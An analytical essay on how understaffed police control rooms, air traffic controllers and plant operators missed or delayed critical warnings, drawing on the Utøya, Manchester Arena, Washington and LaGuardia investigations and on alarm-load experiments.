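At 15:34, nine minutes after the explosion, a witness reported that a suspicious man in police uniform, holding a pistol, had left the scene in a van with the number plate VH 24605. According to a timeline from Politiet, the Norwegian police service, nobody entered this report in the operations log. The usual account is that it then sat in the Oslo operations centre for about 20 minutes before anyone took it up. Kripos did not send a description of the van nationwide until 16:43, 69 minutes after the witness's report. If the usual account is right, most of that delay came after someone had taken up the report.

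The centre was also handling many other calls. At 15:35, for instance, the guard post at Oslo's central railway station called to ask whether to evacuate the station, and the commander of the royal guard also called. Gjørv and colleagues found that the Oslo centre had too few staff, which limited its ability to manage and coordinate the operation. A witness report with a number plate should take priority over almost anything else, but someone has to read it before they can prioritise it. A log entry would at least have let other people in the centre find it.

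The police also had a plan for terrorist attacks, which included roadblocks and immediate mobilisation, but nobody used it on 22 July. Police could have set up roadblocks without anyone finding the witness's report, although the officers there would have had to stop a van they knew nothing about.

### An alert on a dark screen

In the 16:43 alert, Kripos asked every police district to look out for a small grey van. The alert gave the van's number plate as 24605, without the letters. Kripos also asked the districts to confirm that they had received the alert, but did not contact those that failed to reply.

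Nobody in Nordre Buskerud saw the alert. *Evaluering 22. juli 2011* (Lien, Ørn and colleagues, 2011), the district's own evaluation, explains why. Alerts came in on a separate computer in the operations centre, not at any of its three desks. The screen went black when nobody was using it, and the computer had no suitable sound to announce a message. An officer who woke the screen would have seen an inbox in which alerts did not appear. To find one, the officer had to open the shared folders, then the alerts folder, and pick out Nordre Buskerud from a list of all the country's districts and special agencies.

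Many other districts missed the alert for the same reasons, so this criticism applies mainly to the people who ran the national system. According to Gjørv and colleagues, the National Police Directorate decided to set up the system after a robbery in 2004 but only got it working in 2010. The directorate had been warned about weaknesses in the design, and it never tested the system systematically. Kripos sent a test message on 9 June 2011, which Lien and colleagues found among the unseen messages on the Nordre Buskerud computer. Counting the replies to that test could have revealed the fault six weeks before the attack. The fault was apparently easy to fix, because alerts were reaching the right inbox the day after the attack.

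The alert went out 41 minutes before the first emergency call from Utøya. It is hard to say whether it would have helped. At the time of that call the district had 12 officers on duty, about one for every 1,000 square kilometres, so a patrol would have needed luck to meet the van. The alert might have been more useful as a reason to call in staff before the calls started, but Lien and colleagues say they can't tell whether the district would have done so.

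### One officer and three desks

The operations centre in Hønefoss had three desks, but only one officer was on duty on the afternoon of the attack. The district had accepted lone shifts to save money. When the ambulance service transferred the first call from Utøya, the officer was talking to a woman who had been in a road accident. The table shows the next half hour, based on the sound log and interviews in the district's evaluation.

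| Time | At the Nordre Buskerud operations centre |
| --- | --- |
| 17:24 | The officer answers the first call about Utøya. Other emergency calls start ringing at the two empty desks |
| 17:25 | Two officers come in from the break room next door and answer some of them |
| 17:28 | The helpers have left to call in colleagues and collect weapons. The ambulance service, the Oslo police and the leader of the youth organisation all reach the officer |
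| 17:34 | Three other police districts get through to pass on reports of shooting |
| 17:43 | A helper reaches the neighbouring district of Asker and Bærum after about five minutes of trying |
| 17:45 | The acting chief of staff arrives and decides to answer telephones, so that the officer can concentrate on the radio |
| 17:52 | The officer first has time to enter messages in the log |
| 17:55 | An ambulance crew from Oslo, unable to get through by telephone, uses the police radio channel |

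One of the emergency calls lasted 2 minutes and 21 seconds. By 17:54 the ambulance service had received 30 emergency calls about the attack. If the police had received as many in the half hour before 17:54, and each had lasted as long, answering them would have taken more than two people who did nothing else. This estimate is rough because it assumes that one call's length was typical. But the officer also had to direct patrols by radio, call in armed officers, alert other services and keep a log.

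Help happened to be close by, as four of the five officers on duty at the station were in the break room watching the news from Oslo. But the same officers had to go to the island, so the district could staff either the telephones or the patrol cars, and time spent on one delayed the other.

The Central Evaluation Commission's *Summary of Evaluation Report on the Events of 22 July 2011*, the national police evaluation, acknowledges that the police could not answer every call to 112, the emergency number. Some of these calls rang at the empty desks. Others probably went to other police districts, because one of the districts that called at 17:34 was Hordaland, on the other side of the country. The telephone system may have diverted some callers, and worried parents may have called their local police. Either way, each time another district passed on a report, the same officer received another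 call.

People offering help were stuck in the same queue. Asker and Bærum had been trying to get through when the helper reached them. Delta, the police counter-terrorism unit, was already driving towards Utøya but couldn't reach the centre either. At 17:52 the wife of a Delta officer got through and passed on his telephone number. She had already set off for the police station to deliver the message in person. The district's old telephone exchange could do little to prioritise calls from other police forces, so their calls were about as likely to be answered as hers.

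### The boat that nobody had sent for

The island is about 650 metres from the mainland, and the first patrol to reach the shore found no boat it could use. The fire service in Hønefoss had one. An investigator who was helping with the telephones, but had no training on the desks, tried to alert the fire service and couldn't get through. Its control centre had introduced a new priority number in June, and somebody had stored it under the wrong button.

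At 17:37 the officer told the patrols by radio that the fire service knew about the attack and would launch a boat. This was wrong, and the leader of the armed team repeated it at 17:51. The investigator had told the officer that she couldn't get through, but nobody kept a log, so it is unclear when. The firefighters learned of the operation when they saw the police drive past their station with a boat. At 17:56 their control centre told them to stay away because of the shooting. They set out anyway at 18:07, and the police used the firefighters' boat to evacuate the wounded after the arrest.

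A successful call would therefore not have guaranteed a boat. But the police overloaded their own boat, and the Central Evaluation Commission says this contributed to the delay in crossing. A second boat might have prevented the delay.

Both police evaluations were fairly lenient. The Central Evaluation Commission concluded that officers had acted as promptly as possible under the circumstances, and Lien and colleagues called the district's overall performance satisfactory, given the conditions it worked under. In an independent review, Gjørv and colleagues concluded that a faster operation was realistic and that the police could have stopped the gunman earlier. Their view is more convincing because the police had chosen or overlooked some of those circumstances, including a shift staffed by one person, a wrongly programmed button and a poorly tested alert system.

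Gjørv and colleagues also warn against blaming everything on a shortage of staff. A large and well-equipped force did reach the area, but it took longer than necessary because officers, boats and meeting points were poorly coordinated. The warning is fair for officers in the field, but it doesn't really apply to the control room, because the plan made that understaffed centre responsible for the coordination, and telephone calls had overwhelmed it.

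### Manchester's Force Duty Officer

On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at Manchester Arena as the audience was leaving an Ariana Grande concert. The second volume of the Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), a public inquiry chaired by Sir John Saunders, covers the emergency response. Greater Manchester Police made one person, the Force Duty Officer, responsible for the first stage of its response, and that night the officer was Inspector Dale Sexton.

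In the first minutes, Sexton had to command the police response, including the armed officers, and decide what resources to send. He also had to decide whether to declare a major incident, judge whether an attack was still under way, and keep the ambulance and fire services informed. Saunders found that he "quickly became overburdened by the number of tasks", according to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’* (2022). The overload affected who received information, what resources were available and what other commanders decided. Sexton did not declare a major incident, which Saunders called a significant mistake. Other police commanders did not correct this until nearly 1 a.m., more than two hours after the explosion.

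After mistaken reports of gunshots, Sexton declared Operation Plato, the national plan for an armed terrorist moving through a crowd. That was correct given what he had heard, but he didn't tell the other emergency services, although the force's plan required him to. He told the Inquiry that he had deliberately kept the declaration to himself because he expected the other services to withdraw their staff and leave the casualties without help. Saunders instead found that the burden of Sexton's responsibilities "meant that he overlooked it", as quoted in The Independent.

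The two explanations call for different remedies. If Sexton forgot, somebody else could have made the calls, or the control room could have sent a notice automatically as soon as he made the declaration. If he withheld the news on purpose, an automatic notice might have made all the paramedics leave the building, so the rules on when to withdraw would have needed changing first. Saunders's explanation, that Sexton forgot, fits better with the other things that weren't done that night, such as declaring a major incident, which there was no similar reason to avoid.

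The fire service's duty liaison officer reportedly tried to phone Sexton but could not get through. Firefighters did not reach the arena until two hours after the explosion, and only one paramedic entered the scene in the first 40 minutes, according to IQ Magazine's *Manchester attack report slams emergency response*. A more senior police commander could have taken over some of Sexton's work at the arena, but none arrived there for 52 minutes.

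The three services could have used their digital radios instead of depending on one telephone. The radios allow users to form a talk group, a channel on which everyone hears the same message. Police Professional's *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing* lists among the Inquiry's 12 key failures that the control rooms had no talk group for speaking to each other, and that nobody set one up on the night. Because the services had not prepared a talk group, somebody would have had to think of it, choose a channel and persuade the other control rooms to join during the busiest minutes of the response. With a group already running, Sexton could have announced Operation Plato to everyone in one message.

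### Exercises that had found the problem

About a year before the bombing, Manchester's emergency services rehearsed a terrorist attack in an exercise called Winchester Accord, and the Force Duty Officer became overwhelmed. Police inspectors noticed the same weakness. Six months before the attack, they raised concerns about the force's plans at a debriefing with an assistant chief constable (Ng, 2021, *Manchester Arena bombing inquiry*). The Inquiry heard that the force relied too heavily on the Force Duty Officer.

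Greater Manchester Police had run over 100 relevant exercises in two years, and it would be unfair to expect a large force to have dealt immediately with every problem its exercises found. But exercises and inspectors had both raised concerns about the same officer. According to Police Professional's *Chief constable apologises ‘unreservedly’ for ‘inadequate’ response to Manchester Arena bombing*, the Inquiry found that by 2017 the force was well aware that he could become overwhelmed and had not taken adequate steps to deal with the problem.

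Greater Manchester Police admitted that it had not acted on earlier exercises, though doing so could have reduced the burden on the Force Duty Officer. It blamed poor communications, planning, training and strategic leadership. This explains fairly little, because poor leadership could account for almost any failure to act.

The Norwegian case suggests a more specific reason. Gjørv and colleagues write that experience and repeated exercises had shown that thinly staffed operations centres made the police vulnerable, but nothing had changed. In their view, the police had recognised and accepted the vulnerability without really accepting the resulting risk. Lone shifts save money every quiet night, and their danger appears only in a rare emergency. An exercise report can describe that danger, but somebody still has to find the money for a second person, and the next quiet night will make the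 expense seem unnecessary.

Some Norwegian organisations did learn from exercises. Health service staff had practised what to do if their communications systems became overloaded, which proved invaluable on 22 July when parts of those systems failed. Hospitals had also rehearsed for attacks with many victims at several sites. After the bomb, they made space in their emergency rooms, which were already full, and prepared for further attacks with far more casualties than actually came.

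The health service's exercises left people with something specific to do when the channel failed, which seems important. The Winchester Accord exercise showed that the Force Duty Officer would be overwhelmed, but nobody else got a new task as a result. A useful follow-up would have been to reassign some of his duties, rerun the exercise with the same number of calls, and check whether the other services received the messages they needed. Teams that respond to AI incidents could run the same kind of drill.

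### What has changed in Manchester

*Statement from Chief Fire Officer Dave Russel on the Manchester Arena Inquiry* describes several changes the fire service has made that are directly relevant to the failures of that night. A dedicated radio channel now connects the emergency services and their control rooms at all hours. The fire service has also placed a liaison officer alongside the police Force Duty Officer and simplified its procedures so that crews go to the scene automatically.

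The automatic response is probably the most valuable change, because it works even if nobody at police headquarters answers. In 2017 the fire crews waited for information from an officer who had no time to give it, whereas now they go by default. Sending crews towards a possible gunman is dangerous, as Norwegian fire control recognised when it told the Hønefoss crew to stay away. But crews already near the scene can wait at a safe distance while somebody finds out more.

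The liaison officer offers limited protection. Professional Security reports that the officer sits with the Force Duty Officer during working hours and that a dedicated emergency telephone line covers all other times. The Manchester bomb exploded late in the evening, when the fire service would again depend on a telephone. A dedicated line keeps routine calls out of the way, but it solves the problem only if somebody other than an overloaded Force Duty Officer answers it.

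For the police, Saunders recommended regular reviews of the Operation Plato plan that include the views of people who have worked as Force Duty Officer, according to Police Professional's *Counter terror head ‘determined’ inquiry findings help shape response to terrorism*. Such reviews are a sensible way to find tasks that look manageable on paper but aren't, though they don't by themselves reassign those tasks to anyone else.

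There is little evidence that the changes work. Russel said his service had tested them during many major incidents, which is encouraging, but he was speaking for the organisation that made them. An outside body's comparison of how long each service took to receive a warning before and after the changes, under a load similar to 2017's, would be more convincing.

### What faster escalation could have changed

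According to Alalouff, the Inquiry concluded that better coordination and less caution in some decisions might have saved one of the people who died in Manchester, and possibly a second. Injured people might also have been treated sooner. These conclusions cover the whole emergency response, so we can't use them to estimate how many people would have survived if Sexton alone had had less to do.

A quick call from Sexton would have helped the fire service more than the ambulance service. Firefighters could have arrived well before the two-hour mark and helped carry out the injured, but the call could not have made more ambulances available. According to HSJ's *Inquiry into Manchester Arena bombing calls for review of capacity*, only seven of the ambulance service's 319 available vehicles could deploy immediately. The ambulance service also made its own mistakes, such as sending too few paramedics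 into the room where the bomb had exploded and leaving available stretchers unused. It is unclear whether a perfect message from the police would have changed those decisions.

The potential benefit of faster escalation was larger at Utøya, because the gunman was still killing people as the emergency calls came in. Sixty-nine people died in about 69 minutes, an average of one a minute, but there is no reason to think that he killed at a steady rate. At 17:32, eight minutes after the first emergency call, a desperate caller told the police that they were far too late and that everyone on the island had already been shot. The caller was wrong, but if many of the deaths came that early, a better-staffed control room that escalated much faster would still have saved fewer than one person for each minute gained.

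## Blocked radio calls at Washington, 2025, and LaGuardia, 2026

Pilots and air traffic controllers have the kind of shared radio channel that Manchester's emergency services lacked. But when two people speak on the same frequency at once, part of a message can be lost without either of them noticing.

Radio calls were blocked shortly before two recent collisions in the United States. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River in Washington, and all 67 people aboard the two aircraft died. On 22 March 2026 a jet landing at LaGuardia Airport in New York hit a fire truck, and both pilots died. In each case one controller was doing two jobs, which probably did more harm than the blocked call.

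### One speaker at a time

A pilot presses a button to transmit and releases it to listen, so a pilot who is transmitting can't hear anyone else on that frequency. If two people transmit at the same time (pilots say one has "stepped on" the other), others may hear a garbled mixture or only one of the calls. Controllers have no system that shows them when two calls have overlapped, according to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report on the Washington accident by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

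Pilots avoid most overlaps by waiting for a gap, but this works less well when several are waiting for the same gap. Suppose each waiting pilot starts speaking at a random moment within two seconds of the last call ending, and needs half a second to notice that someone else has started. Two waiting pilots will then overlap 44% of the time. With three waiting, the first two to speak will overlap 58% of the time. If two pilots call the same controller on separate frequencies, neither can hear the other start, so the controller will always hear calls longer than two seconds overlap.

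The usual check is the read-back, in which the pilot repeats the instruction and the controller listens for mistakes. A read-back takes up more time on the frequency, and another call can block it too. It also depends on the controller's attention. A pilot who never heard an instruction doesn't know to reply, so only the controller can notice that the read-back is missing, and a busy controller may already be talking to the next aircraft.

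### One controller and two frequencies in Washington

The tower at Washington's Reagan National Airport has separate positions for a local controller, who handles aircraft taking off and landing, and a helicopter controller. On the night of the accident, one person worked both positions, with an assistant. Unlike the lone controller at Überlingen, he had qualified colleagues on duty who could have taken over one of the positions.

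The tower's policy had gradually made it easier to combine the helicopter position with another. According to Soper (2026), *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board, the wording changed from "must be open" in 2016 to "must normally be decombined" by 2023 and only "should" be decombined by 2024. The 2024 revision also dropped the requirement to record why a supervisor had combined the positions. The positions had been combined for more than five hours before the accident. Some controllers preferred combining them because they didn't have to coordinate with a colleague, which is reasonable when traffic is light.

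In the 20 minutes before the collision, the controller handled between 7 and 12 aircraft at a time. He later said he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision and had thought about asking for a second controller, but then a helicopter left and the traffic seemed manageable. The count reached 12 about 90 seconds before the collision. In the final two minutes, he and the pilots made 29 transmissions, or about one every four seconds. The supervisor could have split his positions between two controllers, but later said there had been only one helicopter at a time. There had been as many as five. The supervisor had been supervising for over two hours, and no rule required him to take a break.

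The airplanes and helicopters stayed on separate frequencies, partly because this made it easier to split the positions again. All the pilots could hear the controller, but the helicopter crew and the airliner's crew couldn't hear each other. The helicopter crew therefore didn't hear the airliner's pilots accept an approach to runway 33, which was less common and crossed the helicopter's route. The airliner's pilots didn't hear the helicopter crew report their position.

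The controller also handled callers who couldn't hear one another. About 90 seconds before the collision, the crews of an Air Force helicopter and an American Airlines jet called him at the same time. The jet's crew tried again 45 seconds later, but a medical helicopter's crew talked over them. He was speaking to the jet's crew after their third call when the collision happened.

### The blocked instruction

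The helicopter's instructor pilot was handling the radio while the other pilot flew. The table compares the controller's calls about the airliner with what the crew received, according to the cockpit recorder.

| Time before collision | Controller's call | What reached the helicopter | Instructor's reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 min 57 s | A jet near the Wilson Bridge is circling to runway 33 | The call without the word "circling" | Traffic in sight, requests visual separation |
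| 20 s | Do you have the jet in sight? | The whole question | None before the next call |
| 17 s | Pass behind the jet | Part of the helicopter's call sign and "C-R-J", the jet's type | Aircraft in sight, requests visual separation |

Under visual separation, a pilot who can see another aircraft takes responsibility for avoiding it. The helicopter crew did not hear the word "circling" in the first call because reception was poor. During the third call, one of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit button for 0.8 seconds, perhaps to answer a question the controller had asked three seconds earlier. This blocked the words "two five pass behind that".

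The instructor didn't mention passing behind the jet in his reply, which was a clue that he hadn't heard the instruction. But the reply answered the controller's earlier question and was what the controller expected to hear. The controller approved the request and turned to another aircraft.

The full instruction might not have prevented the collision. The NTSB concludes that the instructor had probably picked out the wrong airplane two minutes earlier, when five were approaching in the dark from the south. Only 5–7% of northbound arrivals in the previous year had landed on runway 33, so he had good reason to expect the jet on the usual approach to runway 1, to his right. The jet was on their left, and six seconds before the collision he told the other pilot to come left, adding, "I think that's why he's asking". From the words "pass behind", the crew could have guessed that the jet was about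 to cross their path, but they would still have had only about 15 seconds to find it, and the controller hadn't told them where to look.

Losing the word "circling" may have mattered more, because it would have suggested the jet's unusual path almost two minutes before the collision, when there was still time to ask a question.

### Why the conflict alert did not lead to a warning

The tower's conflict alert sounded and flashed a label on the controller's display 26 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart. The controller was talking to another helicopter and responded about six seconds later. He should have issued a safety alert to both crews, giving each the other aircraft's position and, if possible, an instruction ending with the word "immediately". Instead he asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet, and he never warned the jet's crew.

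The NTSB says the controller asked a question instead of issuing a safety alert partly because of his workload, since a question takes less thought to compose. He also believed that the instructor could see the jet and would avoid it, as helicopter pilots had many times before. The conflict alert did little to help him judge the danger because it looks and sounds the same whether two aircraft are merely close or about to collide. It had also been audible during 18 controller transmissions in the previous half hour, often enough to make people take it less seriously. His assistant was supposed to watch for conflicts, but when the alert sounded she was writing down what the helicopters were doing.

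A more distinctive alert might have saved a few of those six seconds. A better first call would probably have helped more, because it would have given both crews about 20 seconds' warning and an instruction to follow. The airliner's collision-avoidance system announced traffic at about the same time, but the aircraft was too low for the system to tell the pilots to climb or descend.

### The causes the NTSB ranked higher

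The NTSB did not include the blocked instruction in its statement of probable cause. It first cited the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for placing a helicopter route close to a runway approach, failing to review the route regularly and failing to act on recommendations. At the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet, a helicopter over the river's eastern shore would pass only about 75 feet below a jet approaching runway 33. The NTSB then cited the air traffic system's reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other.

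The statement then cites the helicopter crew's ineffective visual separation and the tower team's loss of awareness under the workload of combined positions. It also cites the Army's failure to make pilots aware of altimeter errors, which led the crew to fly above the route's altitude limit. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

This ranking is convincing because close encounters were so common that a collision could easily have happened on another night, even if every radio call had gotten through. Between January 2018 and February 2025, airplanes and helicopters on two of the area's routes came within 500 feet of each other 348 times. According to Soper, a group of tower staff formed after a near miss at the same spot in 2013 had proposed removing or relocating the route, but the FAA chose not to.

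### A second emergency at LaGuardia

Two controllers were on duty at LaGuardia on the night of 22 March 2026, which was normal. The local controller handled the runway, and the controller in charge of the tower also directed ground traffic. Then a United Airlines flight abandoned takeoff twice and declared an emergency because an odour on board was making flight attendants ill. While the controller in charge coordinated the response, the local controller took over the ground frequency as well, KION reports. He was already busy, as a dozen flights arrived between 11 p.m. and the collision at 11:37, according to The Journal's *Firefighter heard ‘stop, stop’ before LaGuardia jet crash*.

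At 11:35:07 the controller cleared an Air Canada Express jet to land. Fire trucks left their station 21 seconds later to help the United flight, according to KTVZ, and needed to cross the same runway. About 40 seconds after the landing clearance, an overlapping transmission obscured a call. Two days after the accident, the NTSB still didn't know who had made the call, Archie (2026) reported. FOD News (2026), summarising the NTSB's April preliminary report, attributes the call to the lead truck.

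If the blocked call was a request to cross, losing it may have delayed the convoy. The trucks had begun calling the tower more than 90 seconds before the collision, according to FOD News, but the controller cleared them to cross only about 20 seconds before it, when the jet was some 130 feet above the ground. An earlier exchange might have let them cross safely or given the controller time to tell them to wait. But the mistaken clearance itself got through, and a correct read-back would only have confirmed it.

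The controller then tried to stop the convoy, but his first call didn't say who should stop. A firefighter in the lead truck heard it but didn't know whom it was for (Funk, 2026, *NTSB says firefighter heard 'stop, stop' before LaGuardia collision*). He understood when the controller said "Truck 1, stop, stop, stop", but the truck was already on the runway by then (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Newsday (2026) attributes the unclear call to another firefighter. The recording described in Firehouse's *NTSB* supports the account that the controller made it, though another truck's driver also saw the jet and used the radio.

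Saying "Truck 1" first would have taken about half a second. This is the normal order for a radio call, but it's hard to remember when a collision is seconds away, so controllers may need to practise it under pressure.

### A silent alarm and red lights

LaGuardia's surface-detection system, ASDE-X, warns controllers of possible collisions on the ground. It combines radar with signals from transponders, which identify an aircraft or vehicle and help the system locate it. None of the seven emergency vehicles had a transponder. The system therefore couldn't tell them apart or track them reliably, according to preliminary findings reported by FOD News. It didn't connect the lead truck's path with the jet's, and it gave no alert.

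The United emergency had therefore weakened several protections at once. It occupied one controller, left the other with a second frequency to handle, and brought out a convoy that the detection system couldn't track.

The runway entrance lights worked as designed. These red lights come on automatically when it's unsafe to enter a runway, and they stayed on until about three seconds before the collision. Insurance Journal's *NTSB Cites LaGuardia’s Runway Safety System in Collision That Killed 2 Pilots* (2026) explains that the system turns them off two or three seconds before an airplane reaches the intersection. The truck had reached the edge of the runway by the time they went off.

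As the truck approached, its crew had a spoken clearance to cross, but red lights indicated that they shouldn't. The Tupolev's crew at Überlingen also received conflicting instructions, from the controller and their collision-avoidance system, and pilots now have a simple rule for that situation. Drivers need an equally simple rule requiring them to stop at a red light, whatever the controller has said, and ask again.

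### Which remedies would help?

Limiting when controller positions can be combined looks like the most useful remedy for Washington. A separate helicopter controller would have taken five of the 12 aircraft, leaving seven. If 12 aircraft keep one controller busy 90% of the time and the work is proportional to their number, seven keep a controller busy about 53% of the time. In the simple queueing model, the average time to complete a task then falls from ten times the handling time to about twice the handling time. Coordination between the two controllers would use up some of this gain, but probably not most of it.

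The supervisor in Washington could have split the positions without bringing in more staff. LaGuardia had only two controllers, so a strict limit there would have required a third person at night or a pause in arrivals while one controller dealt with the emergency. A pause has no drawback on most nights, and a controller could start one by sending the next jet around for another approach.

After a petition in 1984, the FAA issued one standard for radio equipment that prevents accidental transmissions, such as those from a stuck microphone, and another for equipment that detects overlapping calls and keeps them from blocking each other. Manufacturers widely adopted the first, but only one has ever received approval under the second, which dates from 1994. In 2012, the FAA announced plans to cancel the second standard. It dropped those plans in July 2025, citing the Washington accident, and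 asked for comments on whether the standard was obsolete.

A detector would probably have helped more at LaGuardia, where the lost call came over a minute before the collision, leaving the controller time to ask for a repeat. In Washington, a repeat would have used up several of the last 15 seconds. A detector that reacted to every harmless overlap would also give busy controllers one more alert to ignore, and one that listens to a single frequency would miss callers who overlap on two. Moving everyone to one frequency would let pilots hear each other, but the NTSB acknowledges it would also increase the risk of blocked calls.

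A detector also can't help with a call that never arrives. On 4 August 2026 the crew of Marine One, the US president's helicopter, tried twice to tell the Washington tower that they would take off in three minutes, so that it would stop other departures. The attempts came at 14:31:00 and 14:31:43, according to Airways. According to NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), the tower didn't receive the first call and couldn't understand the second, because the radio site had no clear line of sight to the helicopter. The crew also failed to relay a message through another helicopter facility. They took off anyway, just as an airliner that the tower had cleared was leaving the runway.

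The FAA's preliminary estimate is that the aircraft were 0.82 nautical miles apart horizontally and 700 feet vertically, which met the minimum separation. But the procedure was unsafe if the call failed, because departures continued unless the tower heard from the helicopter. A better rule would keep the helicopter on the ground until the tower acknowledged its call, unless staying there was more dangerous. Five days earlier, the tower had raised the missing calls with the helicopter squadron, whose staff said communications "had been spotty". The FAA's radio technicians said they had received no reports of a problem before the incident. Afterwards they moved the radios to the top of the tower.

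Data link, which sends text messages between controllers and cockpits, would remove some routine calls from the voice frequency and make a missing acknowledgement easier to spot. It's much less suitable for an urgent instruction, because somebody has to read it on a screen. Army pilots told the NTSB that they rarely watched their tablets on Washington's low-level routes because flying was too demanding. One of those tablets could have shown an alert about the airliner 48 seconds before the collision, but its sound did not reach the pilots' helmets.

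Transponders on emergency vehicles are an easier improvement, since an airport has far fewer of these vehicles than aircraft. Transponders would have given ASDE-X a much better chance of warning the LaGuardia controller. He would still have had to reach the right truck by radio within the roughly 20 seconds between the clearance and the collision.

Alerts sent straight to the people in danger avoid this last step. In NTSB simulations of the Washington accident, a newer collision-avoidance system reduced the risk of collision by more than 90% when it could issue instructions at lower altitudes than current rules allow. This is much stronger evidence than exists for any of the radio remedies, though the FAA would still have to check that the system didn't cause dangerous manoeuvres close to the ground.

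### Recommendations and the FAA's replies

The NTSB can recommend changes but can't order them. In March 2025 it issued two urgent recommendations about the helicopter route. The FAA removed the dangerous section from its charts within days, which went further than the NTSB had asked. The NTSB still classified the second recommendation, for an alternative route, as open with an acceptable response when the final report came out in January 2026.

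That report made 33 new recommendations to the FAA, including equipment that alerts controllers or crews to blocked calls, a review of using one frequency when the positions are combined, and conflict alerts that show how serious a conflict is. It also recommended limits on how long supervisors work without a break and a written reason whenever a tower combines another position with local control. Requiring a written reason would not stop a supervisor from giving a poor one and leaving one controller with both jobs.

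The FAA's record gives some reason to doubt that it will adopt all of the recommendations. In 2016 the NTSB asked it to train controllers using two midair collisions from the previous year as case studies. The FAA provided other training and declined to do more, and in 2023 the NTSB closed the recommendation with the status "Unacceptable Action".

In May 2025, before the LaGuardia accident, the FAA recommended that airports with ASDE-X fit transmitters to emergency vehicles but did not require it, according to FOD News. The NTSB's preliminary report assigns no cause. Wilder (2026), in *ASDE-X Failed To Alert in LaGuardia Runway Collision*, reported that the final report would take 12 to 24 months, which puts it between March 2027 and March 2028.

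## Experiments on how people respond to alarms under load

After an accident, investigators often know that an alarm sounded and nobody acted on it, but can't easily tell why. The operator may not have heard it, or may have heard it and assumed it was false. An experimenter can distinguish between these possibilities by controlling when the alarm sounds, how often it is false and how busy the operator is. The experiments lose some realism because nobody is in danger in a simulator and participants often know what kind of signal to expect.

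### Pilots who did not hear the alarm

For the paper *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit*, Frédéric Dehais and his colleagues asked 28 general aviation pilots to make two landings each in a flight simulator. An alert sounded during both landings, once when nothing else was wrong and once while the pilot was dealing with dangerous windshear, a sudden change in the wind. All 28 pilots noticed the alert on the quiet landing, but 11 (39%) did not report it or react appropriately during the windshear. Psychologists call it inattentional deafness when a person concentrating hard on one task misses a sound that would normally be easy to hear.

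With so few pilots, the true share could plausibly be from about a fifth to three fifths. Some of the 11 may also have heard the alert, sensibly prioritized the windshear, and then forgotten about the alert.

Callan, Gateau and colleagues (2018), in *Disruption in neural phase synchrony is related to identification of inattentional deafness*, looked for the same effect in a real four-seat aeroplane. Thirteen pilots and student pilots flew for about an hour each while electrodes on their heads recorded brain activity. They heard roughly 900 short chirps through a headset and had to press a button for one kind, which made up a fifth of the total. An instructor kept them busy with simulated engine failures, low circuits and a search for a hard-to-see grass airstrip.

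The chirps were about 25 to 35 decibels above the background noise, and the pilots had practised telling the two kinds apart. They still missed some, mostly when they were manoeuvring more. Within about a quarter of a second, the brain's response to a missed chirp was less consistent than its response to one the pilot caught. This suggests that the pilots' attention filtered out the sound before they could decide whether to ignore it. But we can't estimate from this study how common such misses are, because Callan and colleagues excluded five other pilots for reasons that included missing too few chirps.

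If pilots miss sounds that are already easy to hear, louder ones probably won't help much and could even make things worse. *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?* describes how harsh alarms add to pilots' stress, so that many first look for a way to silence the noise and only then think about what it means.

A second alarm that sounds at the same moment may also fail, because whatever made the pilot miss the first could easily make the pilot miss both. An alarm that keeps sounding until someone acknowledges it is more likely to be noticed, since the pilot may become less busy. Giving the backup its own distinctive tone adds to the variety of alert sounds, and *Busy and confused?*, a study of 60 people in a simulated aviation task, cites earlier evidence that a large variety can itself impair attention.

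Practice may do more, because hearing the alarm once in calm conditions may help a pilot recognise it later. Only three of the pilots who made the quiet landing first missed the alert during the windshear, which leaves eight misses among those who met the windshear first. If the two groups were the same size, the miss rates were 21% and 57%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in eight.

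Psychologists also disagree about which kinds of load cause the effect. *The unnoticed zoo*, a study of whether people notice animal sounds in music, describes an experiment by Macdonald and Lavie in which 21 of 28 people noticed an unexpected tone during an easy task, but only seven did during a hard one. Murphy and colleagues then failed to find such an effect in four experiments on hearing. The effect may depend on whether the main task occupies the eyes or the ears, and flying mostly occupies the eyes.

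### Raising the alarm rate

In a control room, much of the load comes from other alarms. Reising, Downs and Bayn (2004) studied video recordings of process operators handling upsets in simulator training, and used them to model how quickly a person can respond. Two models supported the industry's limit of ten alarms in the ten minutes after an upset. This evidence is useful, but weaker than a test in which people receive alarms at different rates.

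*How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, published in Chemical Processing, describes an experiment by researchers at Louisiana State University. Engineering and construction management students worked on a pipeline simulator and received one, two, five, ten or 20 alarms in ten minutes. Their response times were about the same with up to ten alarms and significantly longer with 20. Grouping the alarms by priority on the screen reduced the slowdown.

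The students worked for only ten minutes at a time, and a third of their alarms were high priority, far more than the standards recommend. The researchers therefore ran a second study with refinery operators and pipeline controllers, who worked for an hour at 15, 20, 25 or 30 alarms per ten minutes, with only 5% of them high priority. The professionals took an average of 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 seconds at the highest rate, at which alarms began to queue.

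At 180 alarms an hour, one arrives every 20 seconds. If the 26 seconds is all working time, an operator can deal with about 138 alarms in an hour, leaving around 40 in the queue. The operators also got slower as the load rose because they had to spend more time assessing new alarms.

The professionals kept their response times about the same for high and medium priority alarms by spending less time on low priority ones. However, at 30 alarms per ten minutes, they received only one or two high priority alarms. The students received more than three in the same period, although their overall alarm rate was a third as high. The experiment shows that experienced people can maintain their response times to a few urgent alarms during an alarm flood if someone has ranked the alarms correctly. It provides little evidence about a plant like Milford Haven, where 87% of alarms had high priority.

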